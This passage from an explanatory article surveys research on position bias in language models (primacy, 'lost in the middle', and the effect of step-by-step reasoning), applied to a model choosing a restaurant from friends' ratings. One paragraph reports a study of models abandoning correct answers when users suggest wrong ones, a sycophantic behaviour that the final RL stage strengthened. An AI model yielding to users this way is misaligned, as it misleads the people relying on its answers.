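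Training on one format may lead a model to expect the same pattern in another. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models favoured the last option, and suggests that they have learned to expect a conclusion after a long passage of reasoning. Inserting a phrase like "let me think about it" between the options made the models favour later options more strongly. But DeepSeek-V3, which is not a specialised reasoning model, behaved similarly. The paper attributes this similarity to shared training data, but did not test that explanation directly.

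Experiments on a related bias show how researchers could trace position effects to a stage of training. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that give up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. The components responsible existed before the models became assistants, and the final reinforcement learning stage strengthened the effect in 12 of 13 comparisons. When the researchers swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions from before and after that stage, the effect moved 61% to 73% of the way from one version's level to the other's. A similar swap could show whether preference tuning strengthens a bias towards the first person in a prompt.

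### A test of human primacy on chatbots

The psychologist Solomon Asch found in 1946 that people form a better impression of someone when a description lists good qualities before bad ones than when the same words come in the reverse order. Models learn from human writing, so they might have picked up the same habit. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, tested this on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same three positive and three negative adjectives, but one candidate's list started with the positive ones and the other's with the negative ones.

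| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both candidates in one prompt** | | | |
| Chose positive first | 65.5% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Chose negative first | 31% | 47.5% | 0% |
| No preference or refusal | 3.5% | 5% | 100% |
| **Each candidate rated separately** | | | |
| Higher rating for positive first | 9.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Higher rating for negative first | 23% | 59% | 17.5% |
| Equal ratings | 67.5% | 39.5% | 77.5% |

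When GPT-4o compared two candidates, it favoured the one whose good qualities came first, as people do. Gemini split evenly in the comparison, but this could also happen if it always chose candidate A. When rating candidates one at a time, all three models, including GPT-4o, leaned towards the one whose good qualities came last. Hämäläinen suggests that learning to predict the next token may lead models to put more emphasis on nearby words.

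These models are now old, and the test reordered words about one person rather than people in a group. But a similar effect could occur when a prompt lists ratings by restaurant. The noodle bar's ratings would be "9, 9, 1" with Chloe last and "1, 9, 9" with Chloe first. A model that gives later information more weight would rate the noodle bar higher with Chloe first, which would put her at a disadvantage.

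### "Lost in the middle" and newer models

Much of this research began with experiments by Nelson Liu and colleagues in 2023. They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied its position in the list. *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) recounts that models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3 answered best when the document was at the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle. Models built for long texts had the same problem.

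Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on newer models with 20 documents and measured the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of five positions. In English, the difference was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2, whereas the earlier drop for GPT-3.5 could exceed 20 points. Most models still had a U-shaped accuracy curve, but a much flatter one. Chance alone would produce a small gap between the best and worst of five results, so the smallest differences may be mostly noise.

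The newer test was probably easier, because Li and colleagues chose the other 19 documents at random, while the original test used search results for the question. Some larger differences remained in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

Finding one document is also a different task from weighing everyone's preferences. A model may find Ben's rating whenever someone asks for it and still give it too little weight in the group choice. Good results on long texts suggest that the model is less likely to overlook people in the middle of a list, but they don't show that it treats them equally.

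### Whether written reasoning helps

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, every token of that reasoning comes after all the ratings, so the model can use Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's ratings together. If it writes "noodle bar 19, pizzeria 20, curry house 18", its answer can depend on these totals instead of on an impression from the prompt.

Li and colleagues' multiple-choice tests suggest that telling a model to think step by step often reduces the effect of position when a question has a correct answer. The researchers put the correct option at A, B, C and D in turn and measured the largest difference in accuracy between positions. The table shows the results in English, with and without the instruction.

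| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Reasoning reduced the difference in most models but not in GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a difference of 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning. Li and colleagues describe models with a built-in thinking mode, which reason at much greater length, as nearly immune to position bias, but they tested this mode on only two DeepSeek models. They also examined 65 document questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without it. In 38% of them, the version without thinking had failed to compare conflicting information, which a model must also do when making a group choice.

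Reasoning can increase position bias when a question has no correct answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports this bias in choices that depend on tastes such as risk aversion. On a scale where zero means no bias, reasoning raised the estimate from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen 3 8B, the bias changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. The researchers suggest that written reasoning may justify a biased choice instead of correcting it. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* reports a similar pattern, in which reasoning models were less affected by position on factual questions than on questions of human preference.

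Choosing a restaurant without a stated rule is closer to a question of preference. A model that starts with Ana might write that two of the three friends like the noodle bar best, and then recommend it. If it starts with Chloe, it might write that she would hate the noodle bar, and then rule it out and look for a compromise. Both arguments are reasonable, and each makes a different rule seem natural. Asking the model to list everyone's ratings and all the totals before it recommends anything could reduce the effect of who comes first, but the model would still have to choose a rule.

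### Which causes apply to people and which to options

Causal attention and position encodings apply to all text, so they can affect how a model responds to both the order of people and the order of options. The prompt's layout should determine which order matters more. Suppose eight people rate ten restaurants, the prompt lists the ratings by person, and each rating takes six tokens. Moving Ana from first to last shifts her ratings by 420 tokens. Moving the noodle bar from first to last in every row shifts each of its ratings by 54. If the effect depends on how far the ratings move, the order of people should matter more in this layout, and the order of restaurants should matter more when the prompt lists the ratings by restaurant. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

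The evidence for label effects and learned position preferences is much stronger for options than for people. The label experiments all used options, and models see many lists of options in multiple-choice tests and comparisons of answers. For people, the labels would be names, numbers or "You". A model might also learn to prioritize the first speaker because the user usually opens a conversation, but that is conjecture.

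Even for options, the evidence on causes comes from studies of judging answers, finding documents and recalling words, so applying it to group choice is an inference. A direct test would run the same profiles through an open-weight model and change one mechanism at a time. Letting the model use everyone's ratings when it processes each person's, while keeping the usual position encodings, would show how much of any advantage for the first person comes from causal attention. Repeating the test with restaurants as the segments would show how much of any advantage for the first option does.
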